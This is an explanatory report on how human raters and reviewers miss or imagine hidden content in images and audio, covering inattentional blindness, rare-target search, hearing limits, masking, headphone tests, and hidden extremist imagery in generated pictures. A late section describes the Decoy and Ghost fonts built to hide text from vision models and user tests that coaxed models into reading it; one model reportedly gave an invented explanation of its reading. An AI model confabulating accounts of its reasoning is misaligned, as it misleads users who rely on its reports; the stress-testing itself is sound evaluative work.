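In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last case. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* reports that the gorilla was 48 times the size of a 5-millimetre nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although most of those twenty had looked directly at it. None of the participants without medical training noticed it.

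The wider medical evidence is less clear. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 articles and concluded that inattentional blindness may contribute to medical errors, but that most of the studies do not clearly separate it from other causes. In one study, three of the radiographs contained a gorilla, so anyone who spotted the first would have known to look for more. If participants are asked to look for any abnormality, an abnormality is not truly unexpected.

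A rater choosing the more attractive of two market scenes is in much the same position as the people counting passes, because the task does not require finding a word and the rater has no reason to expect one. The effect is awkward to measure in rating work because each rater can supply only one clean trial. Once raters are asked "Did you notice anything else?", they will look for hidden content in every later image.

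The eye-tracking result also implies that an interface log can't prove a rater noticed something. If a log shows that a rater enlarged the corner with the letters and spent four seconds there, the rater had a chance to see them but may not have noticed them.

Selecting better raters is unlikely to help much. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 articles which found that standard measures of cognitive ability barely predict who notices unexpected objects. Noticing depends more on how closely the object resembles what people are looking for. People who track black shapes and ignore white ones are more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey shape than a light grey one. By analogy, raters who have been looking for malformed hands may notice a sixth finger long before they notice a word formed by shadows.

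### When the target is rare

A reviewer with a rule against hidden words expects them, at least in principle, but they hardly ever appear. People miss a larger share of targets when *prevalence*, the share of items that contain a target, is low. A 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew psychologists' attention to this effect. Participants searched artificial baggage images, and their miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

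The usual explanation relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell targets from other items (*sensitivity*, d′) from how much evidence they need before they report a target (the *criterion*, c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that when half the images contain a target, a reviewer finds 90% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other images. When targets become rare, the reviewer finds only 70% of them but raises a false alarm on only 2% of the other images. In both cases d′ is about 2.6, so the reviewer sees equally well. The criterion has risen from 0 to about 0.76, which means the reviewer has become more reluctant to say "present".

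Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The criterion moved towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible results lacked the data needed to include them.

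The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms correct answers of "absent", so people learn to expect no target. Most review work has no such feedback, so the effect may be smaller for reviewers than in laboratory studies. When people sort ambiguous items into categories without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect and lead them to widen the rare category. For example, a reviewer who has seen few truly violent images might begin to count milder ones as violent.

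People who get no feedback can miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, paid people £12 to search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times on their own computers. The target appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 participants and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. The low-prevalence group missed more targets, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The evidence is partly correlational, because researchers cannot assign people to let their minds wander, but the setting is close to online rating work. If the result holds, shorter sessions might help more than warnings about rare targets.

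### Rare violations in labelling and review

Violations are rare in much of what platforms show people. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), from Pinterest, gives this as one reason measuring them is slow. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses 1 in 1,000 as a typical rate for violations that a moderation system has missed, and recommends estimating such rates with a standard error of at most 20% of the rate. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that requires a random sample of about 25,000 items. PPC Land's *metas secret weapon against content chaos*, a trade-press account of research at Meta, says that a trained reviewer produces several hundred labels a week. At 400 a week, one reviewer would need more than a year to label the sample and would come across a violation every two or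 three weeks. If the reviewer missed half of the violations, the estimate would be half the true rate.

Reviewers who work through a monitor's queue see violations much more often, but any particular kind of violation may still be very rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a queue full of nudity and violence could contain almost no hidden figures, and its reviewers would get little practice at finding them.

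Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report the closest test to paid labelling in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They first reanalysed experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in each block and received no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average.

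Epping and colleagues then took majority votes among seven students, and the miss rate went up. If each of three people finds a target with probability p, the chance that at least two find it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. The same holds for seven people. If each finds 70% of targets independently, a majority finds 87%, but if each finds 10%, a majority finds about 0.3%.

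Content that appears only in unusual views is likely to be in the second group. A labelling project could catch much more of this content by sending an image for a second look whenever a single rater reports something hidden, instead of treating that rater as an outlier. If seven independent raters each have a 10% chance of seeing the word BREAD, the chance that at least one sees it is 52%. The gain would be smaller if all seven had similar screens, because they would miss the same things. The project would also have to check more false reports.

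Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images and compete for rewards. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition. The researchers mixed in images with known answers to give workers feedback, and set the share of cancerous cells among these to either 20% or 50%. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when the share was 50%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and let the researchers correct the remaining bias afterwards. A review team could copy this by adding known examples of hidden figures to the queue, if they appear at a size where reviewers can see them.

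*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, which supports the approach, but they also increased false alarms.

### What a hint changes

Hints work well against inattention. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing routine readings found lesions in 39 patients (65%). Two radiologists who knew which type of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients (about 93%). Both groups read the same scans, so the difference came from the readers and what they knew. Since every patient had a lesion, these figures do not show how often the hint would lead readers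 to report a lesion that was not there.

Knowing what a picture contains also changes how much of it people can make out. Brady and Oliva summarise research on *visual hindsight bias*, in which people who know what a blurred picture shows recognise it at a different level of blur from people who don't. In a related experiment from 1964, people who started with a very blurred picture had more trouble recognising it as it came into focus. Brady and Oliva suggest that people become attached to a wrong guess because they can't think of another one. In their own experiments, observers knew both possibilities and showed no such delay as a picture approached. A hint may help by giving the viewer a second possibility to test.

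However, Oliva and colleagues report that when one picture in a good hybrid dominates, viewers find it almost impossible to switch to the other at will until the viewing distance changes. So a rater told to "look for the word BREAD" may still not find it at full size. The hint should help only if the word is poorly masked, and only a change of size would reveal a well-masked word.

Researchers who test hints should include pictures with nothing hidden in them. People who expect a face in the clouds often find one, and a rater told to look for letters may report them in ordinary shadows. In signal detection theory, a hint can raise sensitivity (how well raters distinguish pictures with hidden content from those without), lower the criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting something), or both. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects by counting only successful finds.

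### Differences between viewers

Some people cannot see certain image content at any size, even with a hint. Most people have three types of colour-sensitive cell in the retina. In red-green colour deficiency, one type is missing or responds to nearly the same wavelengths as another, so certain reds, greens and browns look alike. This deficiency affects about 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent, and fewer men in most other populations.

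The Ishihara test, which opticians have used for about a century, relies on view-dependent content in plates of coloured dots. On most plates, people with ordinary colour vision read a number that people with a colour vision deficiency cannot see or read differently. On a few, random variation in red and green distracts people with ordinary colour vision, who see only a jumble, while many people with a deficiency can read a number from the remaining differences. A picture built on the same principle could show a word to some users and hide it from nearly every rater.

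In a pool with equal numbers of men and women and the rates above, about 4% of raters would have a red-green deficiency. A panel of three would have about a 12% chance of including at least one such rater, and a panel of 19 would have about a 56% chance. Even if a panel included one, a majority vote would usually discard what that person saw. A project could recruit such raters on purpose, or use software that simulates colour deficiencies. Simulation shows fairly well which distinctions are lost, but a viewer with ordinary colour vision may still need to be told where to look.

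Sharpness of vision varies too. Bach points out that blurring a hybrid by any means leaves only the coarse image, so a short-sighted rater without their glasses might read BREAD from a normal distance. Brady and Oliva, like most laboratories, admitted only observers with normal or corrected vision. That makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out the variation in eyesight among real raters and users.

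### From the laboratory to paid rating

Visual angle is calculated the same way for any image, but the exact distances from hybrid experiments probably do not apply to generated images. Laboratory hybrids use filters to separate coarse structure from fine, whereas in a generated picture of a market street, the same shadow can form part of both a doorway and a letter. The hidden content in such pictures could be easier or harder to notice than in a hybrid face, and only tests with generated images can show which.

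Exposure times from these experiments transfer poorly to rating. The shorter of Ma and colleagues' two average rating times, 5.7 seconds, is more than 100 times as long as the flashes in the 1999 face experiment. A rater with that much time could examine both coarse and fine structure. But more time does not guarantee success, since the radiologists who missed the gorilla were not working from brief flashes. Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable difference between searches with and without time limits, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

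Training is a limited safeguard. Meta's reviewers train for about two months, according to PPC Land, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how rarity shifted their criterion. Results conflict on whether expertise helps people notice unexpected objects. Hults and colleagues report that 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard in a simulated traffic stop. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* found that expertise can also make people more likely to miss things. Experience probably helps when the object is a kind of danger people have learned to look for, as a gun is for police, but few reviewers have that kind of experience with hidden images.

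Raters and reviewers receive different instructions, so different research applies to them. The gorilla experiments are a better guide to how raters perform, while studies of rare targets are a better guide to reviewers who know the rule. A general instruction to report "anything unusual" is an intermediate case, and the lesion study suggests that naming the type of content would work better.

Students and online volunteers lose nothing by missing a letter T. Higher stakes may reduce the low-prevalence effect, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards do, but they do not remove it. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians missed cancers at 1% prevalence, when they believed they were screening real patients, but found the same cancers at 50% prevalence, when it was obvious they were in an experiment. Paid raters have less at stake than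 those clinicians, and if they are paid per item, zooming out on each one costs them money.

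## Hearing experiments: how playback and the listener change what is heard

Raters can turn up the volume or put on headphones to hear a recording differently, much as they can lean back or zoom out to see an image differently. They may then hear something that was inaudible before. How much these changes help depends on the limits of human hearing, the equipment, and what the listener expects to hear.

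### What the ear can detect

Engineers measure the level of a sound in decibels, from its pressure p:

level = 20 · log₁₀(p / 20 micropascals)

Conversation is at about 60 decibels, and every extra 20 decibels multiplies the sound pressure by ten. The *hearing threshold* is the quietest level at which a person can detect a tone in silence. Like contrast sensitivity, it depends heavily on frequency, which for sound means vibrations per second, or hertz (Hz). ISO 226, an international standard on loudness, puts the typical threshold for young adults at −5 decibels at 4,000 Hz and 2 at 1,000 Hz, but at about 27 at 100 Hz and 79 at 20 Hz. Turning down the volume therefore makes some sounds inaudible long before others. If a clip has a voice at 60 decibels and a 100 Hz hum at 35, a rater who lowers the volume by 10 decibels can no longer hear the hum but still hears the voice easily.

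Thresholds rise with age, particularly at high frequencies, as the linguist Dominic Watt explains in the University of York's *Expert Reaction* (2018). The 2000 edition of another standard, ISO 7029, estimates the median rise since the age of 18 as

rise in threshold = α · (age − 18)²

For men, α is 0.004 at 1,000 Hz and 0.022 at 8,000 Hz, so a typical man of 60 has lost about 7 decibels at 1,000 Hz and 39 at 8,000 Hz. Women lose less at 8,000 Hz. A 2017 edition revised the figures.

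The Mosquito, a device that Howard Stapleton introduced in Wales in 2005, plays a tone of about 17,400 Hz outside shops to drive away loitering teenagers. Most people past their mid-twenties can't hear it. Teenagers soon turned a similar tone into a ringtone that their teachers couldn't hear.

A 50-year-old rater could listen carefully to a clip containing the Mosquito tone on excellent headphones and approve it, and a hint would almost certainly not help. The age limit isn't sharp, since some older people can hear the tone if it is loud enough and some young people with damaged hearing can't. The file's sampling rate also matters, because digital audio can store frequencies only up to half that rate. A speech generator that produces 24,000 samples per second therefore can't output anything above 12,000 Hz. Music files usually have 44,100 samples per second, which is enough for the Mosquito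 tone.

### Sounds that hide other sounds

A sound that is audible in silence can be inaudible when another sound masks it. In *simultaneous masking*, both sounds play at once. The effect is strongest when their frequencies are close, and low sounds generally mask higher ones better than high sounds mask lower ones.

The ear behaves roughly like a row of overlapping filters, each of which responds to a narrow band of frequencies. Brian Glasberg and Brian Moore estimated in 1990 that the filter centred on frequency f has a width of

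width = 24.7 · (4.37 · f / 1,000 + 1) Hz

which is about 133 Hz for a filter centred on 1,000 Hz. Mostly, only noise inside that band hides a 1,000 Hz tone. As a rule of thumb, people can detect the tone once it is about as powerful as the noise in its band.

Suppose a clip contains hiss at 60 decibels, spread evenly over 10,000 Hz. The band around 1,000 Hz receives 1.3% of the hiss's power, or about 41 decibels. Listeners can hear a tone in that band once it reaches roughly 41 decibels, compared with 2 in silence. The tone is then still 19 decibels quieter than the hiss as a whole, so comparing the overall levels of two sounds doesn't show whether one hides the other.

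In *temporal masking*, a loud sound hides a faint one that doesn't overlap with it. The faint sound can come up to about a tenth of a second after the loud one, or a few thousandths of a second before it. Brief speech sounds are also vulnerable when the background noise rises and falls quickly. Vowels last long enough for the listener to catch them between peaks, but one peak can cover a consonant completely, according to *Spectral weighting for sentence recognition in steady-state and amplitude-modulated noise*. A drumbeat could hide the end of "can't", so that a listener hears "can".

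Some companies have sold recordings of deliberately masked speech. A book from the National Academies Press describes "subliminal" self-help tapes with spoken suggestions under music or the sound of waves. Other tapes sped the voice up until it became an unintelligible whine, with as many as 100,000 suggestions an hour, or about 28 a second. A listener might be able to understand the sped-up suggestions by slowing the tape down, if the recording kept enough detail.

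Lossy audio formats such as MP3 rely on masking too. The encoder estimates which parts of a recording a typical listener won't hear, then stores them in less detail or drops them. At low data rates, many encoders also discard everything above about 16,000 Hz, including any Mosquito tone. A rater who hears a compressed preview may therefore miss sounds that are present in the original file a user downloads.

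### What speakers and rooms remove

*The Headphone and Loudspeaker Test–Part II* (Wycisk, Sander and colleagues, 2023) tested which low tones people could hear on their own equipment. After exclusions, 211 online participants remained. The table shows the share who answered a counting task correctly at each frequency.

| Equipment | 20 Hz | 60 Hz | 100 Hz | 140 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones (80 people) | 31% | 90% | 96% | 90% |
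| Freestanding loudspeakers (29) | 28% | 76% | 93% | 83% |
| Laptop speakers (102) | 21% | 37% | 67% | 76% |

Nearly two thirds of the laptop users missed a 60 Hz tone that nine in ten headphone users heard. The study may even overstate how many laptop users heard the tones. Laptop speakers can't reproduce 20 Hz, yet 21 people apparently heard it, and Wycisk and colleagues suspect that the laptops' audio processing created some other sound. They also excluded phones and tablets, which usually have even smaller speakers.

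Small devices that combine the left and right channels can lose content at any frequency. Suppose a voice is in both channels, but the right copy is inverted, so its pressure rises whenever the left copy's falls. The voice is audible on headphones, but a phone with a single speaker adds the two copies together, and they cancel out.

Rooms also change sounds. *Adaptive auditory brightness perception* notes that echoes strengthen some frequencies and weaken others before the sound reaches the eardrum. Traffic or a fan masks quiet parts, like the hiss in the example. Losing some frequencies can also change how the rest sounds. In experiments reported in *Simulation of hearing loss can induce pitch shifts for complex tones*, healthy listeners could hear a tone's pitch shift when researchers removed some of its components.

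### Checking for headphones

Headphones avoid many of these problems if raters wear them. In 2017, Kevin Woods, Max Siegel, James Traer and Josh McDermott published a quick test of whether listeners are wearing headphones. The listener hears three 200 Hz tones and picks the quietest. One tone is 6 decibels quieter than the others, and another is at full strength but has one of its two channels inverted. Over loudspeakers, the inverted tone's channels partly cancel in the air, so the listener wrongly picks it as the quietest. Headphones prevent this by sending each channel to a separate ear, so the inverted tone sounds about as loud as usual and the listener picks the right one. Listeners pass if they answer at least five of six trials correctly.

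In the laboratory, everyone with headphones passed the test, and so did 18% of those with loudspeakers, but each group had only about 20 people. When Woods and colleagues gave the test to a large online group they had told to wear headphones, 35% failed.

The test is less accurate on people's own equipment. Milne, Bianco and colleagues (2020), in *An online headphone screening test based on dichotic pitch*, recruited 100 people they trusted to follow instructions, many of them colleagues in hearing research. With headphones 86% passed, but with loudspeakers so did 42%. Wycisk and colleagues found pass rates of 92.5% and 42%. People can pass with a single earbud, or by sitting close to one loudspeaker. If Milne and colleagues' rates had applied to Woods and colleagues' online group, of whom 65% passed, the share who really wore headphones would have been only

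(0.65 − 0.42) / (0.86 − 0.42) ≈ 52%

Milne and colleagues' alternative test uses an illusion called Huggins pitch. Both ears receive the same noise, except that one ear's copy is inverted in a narrow band around 600 Hz. The brain compares the two copies and hears a faint tone that neither channel contains alone. This makes the tone an unusually pure example of view-dependent content. Listeners must pick which of three bursts of noise contains the tone. When a pass required six correct answers out of six, 81% of headphone users and 20% of loudspeaker users passed. Requiring people to pass both tests cut the loudspeaker figure to 7% but also rejected 40% of headphone users.

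The researchers then gave both tests to 100 paid strangers and stressed that they had to wear headphones. The scores looked like a mix of 60% headphone results and 40% loudspeaker results. Some of the people behind that 40% may have followed the instructions but had poor headphones or a noisy room.

How much a pass proves depends on h, the share of people who wore headphones to begin with. Using Wycisk and colleagues' rates for the Woods test,

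share of passers with headphones = 0.925h / (0.925h + 0.42(1 − h))

If 60% of participants wear headphones, about 77% of those who pass the test are wearing them. Wycisk and colleagues found that only 18% of participants used headphones when nobody had asked them to, and at that rate about a third of those who passed would be wearing them. They recommend asking people what they are using before revealing what the study needs, then asking those without headphones to switch. Everyone takes the test, but the study keeps everyone who was already using headphones and rejects the others only if they fail.

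Even a reliable headphone check reveals little about the listener's hearing. Conventional hearing tests need calibrated equipment, so *Web-based psychoacoustics* presents an online procedure to sort participants into those with and without normal hearing, drawing on telephone tests that use clearly audible sounds. Such a test might catch substantial hearing loss, but it is unlikely to show whether someone can hear 17,400 Hz.

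### One recording, two names

In May 2018, people on social media argued about a short clip in which some heard "Laurel" and others "Yanny". The clip came from an online dictionary's recording of the word "laurel", which somebody had apparently played through speakers and re-recorded. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Laurel or Yanny?* (2018), the sound below about 1,000 Hz resembles "Laurel" and the sound above it resembles "Yanny".

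Gwilliams and Wallisch (2020), in *Immediate ambiguity resolution in speech perception based on prior acoustic experience*, analysed survey answers from 7,195 people who had heard the original clip and two filtered versions. Almost 90% heard "Laurel" when the high frequencies were reduced, but only about 30% did when the low frequencies were reduced.

Differences between listeners also mattered, though less than filtering. The researchers measured each effect with φ, which is 0 when two things are unrelated. Filtering had a φ of 0.25 to 0.28. People with names like Laura were more likely to hear "Laurel", and people with names like Jenny to hear "Yanny", with a φ of 0.13. Gwilliams and Wallisch call the effect of names "on par" with filtering, which seems overstated because its φ is about half as large. Loudspeaker users heard "Laurel" slightly more often than headphone users (φ of 0.07),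 but people chose their own equipment, so other differences between the groups could be responsible.

The share who heard "Laurel" also rose with age, as expected if older people hear less of the high-frequency sound. Between the ages of 17 and 46 the correlation was 0.95, but this is based on averages for each year of age, and age is a much weaker predictor of what an individual will hear.

Most people hear the same name every time, but earlier sounds can change which name they hear. *Putting Laurel and Yanny in context* (Bosker, 2018) reports an online experiment in which more than 500 people heard a spoken telephone number before versions of the clip. Removing the number's high frequencies made the high frequencies in the clip stand out more, and listeners reported "Yanny" slightly more often. Removing the number's low frequencies had the opposite effect. In a long rating session, a muffled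 clip could similarly affect how a rater hears the next one, although none of these studies tested that.

Daniel Pressnitzer and colleagues point out in *Auditory Perception* that people often don't notice when a sound is ambiguous. A rater who clearly hears "Laurel" has no reason to replay the clip or mark it as uncertain. The wording of a question can also hide the ambiguity. Brad Story, a speech scientist, told National Geographic (2018) that being offered two names had primed listeners before they pressed play, and that a fair test would simply ask what they heard.

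### Speech that people take for whistling

Some prompts help people hear words that really are in a recording. To make *sine-wave speech*, researchers track the changing resonances of a voice and replace the recording with three or four pure tones that follow them. This preserves the pattern of those changes but removes everything else that makes a voice sound like a voice, as *Sinewave Synthesis* explains. Robert Remez, Philip Rubin and two colleagues introduced the method in *Speech perception without traditional speech cues* (1981) and reported that listeners could identify a sentence from three tones, even though the tones sounded obviously unnatural.

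Few people recognize sine-wave speech as speech without being warned. Davis reports in *An Introduction to Sine-Wave Speech* that most new listeners hear several whistles or science-fiction noises. Once they have heard the original recording, they hear the same tones as a fully intelligible sentence. Experiments by Remez, Rubin and colleagues (1994) in *On the Perceptual Organization of Speech* suggest that general rules for grouping similar sounds can't explain this, because the tones break those rules and still combine into speech.

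Playing the original gives away the words, so the sudden clarity doesn't prove that the tones contained them. Better evidence comes from listeners who know only that they will hear a sentence and still write down the right words. A general warning that some clips contain speech that sounds like whistling could help reviewers in the same way. Davis notes that after a few examples people often understand new sentences at the first attempt, so experienced raters may hear speech that most users would take for noise.

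### Reversed speech and imagined messages

More specific prompts can make people hear words that nobody recorded. In the early 1980s, some North American preachers claimed that rock records contained backward satanic messages that influenced people who played the records normally. *Subliminal Messages* (Vokey and Read, 1985) reported what 65 students could tell from ordinary speech played backwards.

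| Judgment | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the speaker was a man or a woman | 98.9% | 50% |
| Whether one man or two spoke a pair of passages | 78.5% | 50% |
| Whether the language was English, French or German | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Whether the sentence contained a particular word | 55.8% | 50% |
| Whether it was a question or a statement | 52.1% | 50% |
| Whether two sentences meant the same | 44.8% | 50% |
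| Whether the sentence made sense | 45.2% | 50% |
| Which of five categories it belonged to, such as nursery rhyme or advertisement | 19.4% | 20% |

The students learned a good deal about the voices but almost nothing about what the sentences meant. Two scores were reliably worse than guessing, which is odd, but people who understood the sentences would not score that way. The reversed sentences also showed no sign of influencing the students unconsciously. For instance, hearing a reversed sentence about a "reed instrument" didn't make students more likely to write "reed" when they later heard the word, which can also be spelled "read".

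Begg, Needham and Bookbinder (1993), in *Do backward messages unconsciously affect listeners?*, found a similar split between sound and meaning. Students could later recognise reversed statements if they had first heard them in reverse, but not if they had first heard them forwards.

For their final test, Vokey and Read played the 23rd Psalm and Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" backwards and listened for anything that resembled English. They picked out 12 phrases, including "Saw a girl with a weasel in her mouth". They then asked the students to listen for each phrase, sometimes in the passage it came from and sometimes in the other one. The students' answers matched the researchers' 84.6% of the time.

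After the students had listened to the reversed poem five times for other phrases, the researchers told them a new phrase that fitted it. This time 83.1% heard the phrase, and 81.5% of those said they had not heard it on any earlier play. So about two thirds of all the students heard it only after being told what to listen for.

These results would look like successful detection in many experiments. If the students' errors were evenly split between misses and false alarms, 84.6% corresponds to a d′ of about 2. The phrases from the other passage show that listeners don't accept every suggestion, because the words have to fit the sounds, but they can't show that anyone put a message there. If a reviewer asks five colleagues whether they can hear "I saw Satan" in a clip, all five might honestly say yes even though the resemblance is a coincidence.

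In the same paper, Vokey and Read embedded the word "sex" three or four times in each of a set of holiday photographs. None of the students noticed it, although they could see it once somebody pointed it out. Seeing the word may have felt to them much like hearing the phrase in the poem, but nobody had deliberately put the phrase in the poem.

A project could separate missed content from imagined content by telling new listeners that a clip may contain speech, without suggesting any words, and comparing what they write down. They should mostly write the same thing if the speech is real and clear enough, and disagree or write nothing if the resemblance to speech is a coincidence. Some of the clips should have nothing hidden in them, as in tests of hints for pictures. For a suspected reversed message, the project should also play the file backwards to these listeners, who should be able to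 understand a deliberately reversed sentence without help.

### The cost of another listen

All of these checks take longer with sound than with pictures. A rater can put a thumbnail beside the full-size image and compare them in a second or two, but has to hear clips one at a time and remember the first while listening to the next. If 1,000 clips last 72 seconds each, playing them all once takes 20 hours, and each additional playback setting adds another 20. Faster playback saves time but can hide short consonants. A transcript is quicker to read, but it leaves out hums and high-pitched tones, and gives only one name for a clip that can be heard as either of two names.

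Replaying a clip on the same equipment may not help much. It can't restore a tone that the speaker doesn't reproduce, and after five plays of the reversed poem, most students still hadn't noticed a phrase that they heard as soon as somebody named it. With the same number of listening hours, a project would probably find more by giving each clip to people of different ages with different equipment and following up anything that even one of them reports.

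## Cases outside the laboratory

In the experiments on sight and hearing, the researchers knew what each item contained. Outside the laboratory, often only the person who made an image knows that it has a second reading. If the second reading arose by accident, nobody knows about it until a viewer notices it.

### Hidden words and hidden hate

In 2023, pictures much like the market street became a fad on social media. People had found that an image generator could blend a word or a second picture into an ordinary scene. In one widely shared example, a group of cats spelled out "Gay Sex", and in another, the outlines of a film poster formed the McDonald's logo. Some users called the messages subliminal. Apolinário Passos, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that this description was "a bit sensationalist", and most of the messages weren't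 subtle, according to the article.

That is probably true of the pictures that went viral, but those are a biased sample. People share a trick picture because they can see the trick, so a picture containing a word that nobody noticed was unlikely to go viral.

Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, soon used the effect to hide an antisemitic caricature, Nazi symbols, portraits of Hitler or racist slogans in scenes that looked innocent. The extremism researcher Olivier Cauberghs described these images in *For the Lulz?*, a November 2023 article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) (Cauberghs, 2023). Cauberghs writes that the hidden content often goes unnoticed and works as an inside joke for people who know to look. The article reproduces examples but gives no count of the images examined and reports no test of how many viewers missed the content.

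Cauberghs also asks how moderators can tell a deliberate figure from *pareidolia*, the tendency to see faces and other familiar shapes in random patterns. Vokey and Read's students had the same difficulty with reversed speech. A slogan several words long is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a vague profile in clouds could be. A reviewer who removed every picture of that kind would remove many that contain no deliberate figure.

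The fullest collection of examples is *Propaganda for Fun*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that tracks antisemitism. It includes a winter cabin with a hidden Nazi death's head on Telegram, women in a field with a Nazi sun wheel on Gab, and people crossing a stretch of water on TikTok, with a call for mass deportation spelled out across the picture. The ADL gives a screenshot and the platform for each example, which is good evidence that the images circulated but not that reviewers missed them, because the ADL does not report whether any reviewer opened them. It says the hidden content is usually easiest to see from a distance or when the picture is small, as the research on hybrid images would predict.

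On April 20, 2024, Hitler's birthday, a white supremacist group in Michigan rented three roadside billboards near Detroit. One showed an apparently AI-generated mountain range with a portrait of Hitler hidden in it. The company that sold the space apologised and said the messages had been "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters".

Checking a proof at a desk is a particularly poor way to approve a billboard. A common US billboard is about 14.6 metres wide. A 30-centimetre-wide proof viewed from 60 centimetres away fills the same angle as that billboard does from 29 metres, but most drivers first see the billboard from much farther away. From 300 metres, it fills the same angle as a 3-centimetre thumbnail viewed from 60 centimetres, so the public gets the view in which coarse hidden content is clearest. The company didn't say in its statement whether its "filters" were people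 or software, or what size of image they checked, so this mismatch is only a plausible explanation.

The Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI), an Australian charity, wrote in *Generative Hate* that AI at the time could produce these images but not decode them, so people had to detect them. OHPI cited no test to support this claim.

### A font with two readings

In July 2026, Mixfont, a small font company, published a typeface designed around this supposed weakness of AI. Each character in its *Decoy Font* is a hybrid image of two letters, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other as a soft grey blur behind them. The outlines spell a decoy and the blurred letters spell the real message, so a single image reads "SORRY ROBOT" up close and "HAPPY HUMAN" from farther away.

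Mixfont's founder, Eric Lu, posted screenshots in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 read only the decoy text. According to Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI*, both models answered "binge shows" when shown a picture whose blurred letters read "sleep early". These are single attempts that Mixfont chose to publish, and the company concedes that a simple prompt could lead some models to the hidden letters.

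Other people tried it within hours, and many reported their results in *Decoy Font*, a Hacker News thread started by the user ray__.

| What the user did | Model | What it read |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the text in the image | GPT, Claude and Gemini | The decoy |
| Asked again, adding that there was a second, hidden text | GPT-5.6 | The hidden message |
| The same | Gemini | Part of the hidden message |
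| The same | Claude | Not the hidden message |
| Asked what the message was and said to "look closely" | GPT-5.5 | Both |
| Asked whether it could read both messages | Gemini Flash | Both, with one letter too many |
| Shrank the image to 150 by 150 pixels | Gemma E4B, a small open model | The hidden message |

One user also reported that Claude and ChatGPT had no trouble with either phrase. In *Decoy is an ambigious font that "hides" from AI*, Dugnutt (2026) concluded from the thread that the font doesn't work very well against AI.

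The successes also need some caution. When one user told GPT-5.6 Sol about a hidden message, the model gave the right words and named the typeface, which was only days old. The model had probably found Mixfont's page online, where both phrases appear. Gemini Flash explained its reading with an invented account of how each outlined letter turns into another. Nobody in the thread checked whether the same hints would produce false reports of hidden text in pictures that had none.

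Human readings varied with the viewer and the viewing conditions. Dezeen reports that people usually see the dark, blurred letters more vividly, but Dugnutt said the outlined text was clearer, and several people in ray__'s thread saw only the decoy until they squinted. One read "Sorry robot" first with reading glasses on and "Happy human" first with them off. Another saw the decoy because a browser extension had darkened the page's background. Someone who held a phone at an intermediate distance read mixtures such as "SAPPY ROMAN".

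The font separates viewers who pick up fine detail from those who don't. Eyesight, screen settings and distance can put a person in either group, so the font doesn't really separate people from machines.

All these tests date from July 2026. Lu told Dezeen that models might read the font easily within a few months, so the results are a poor guide to newer models.

A few days earlier, Lu had released another typeface, which depends on movement instead of distance. In Mixfont's *Ghost Font*, the message consists of dots that drift one way against a background of dots drifting the other way. People can see the letters while the video plays, but not in any single frame. The video also contains a stationary decoy, which Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra read in place of the message until Lu told them exactly what technique to look for. Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to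 baffle AI* (2026) reports that a journalist got the same result with ChatGPT and Gemini. A human reviewer who checks videos from still frames would also miss the message.

### The robot hand

Nobody set out to hide anything in the next case. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, in an early version of the procedure that developers now use for image generators. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors read a description of the task in a sentence or two, watched two clips of one to two seconds each, and picked the better one. They could also call the clips equal or say that they couldn't compare them. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average, slightly less than the faster of Ma and colleagues' two averages for pairs of images.

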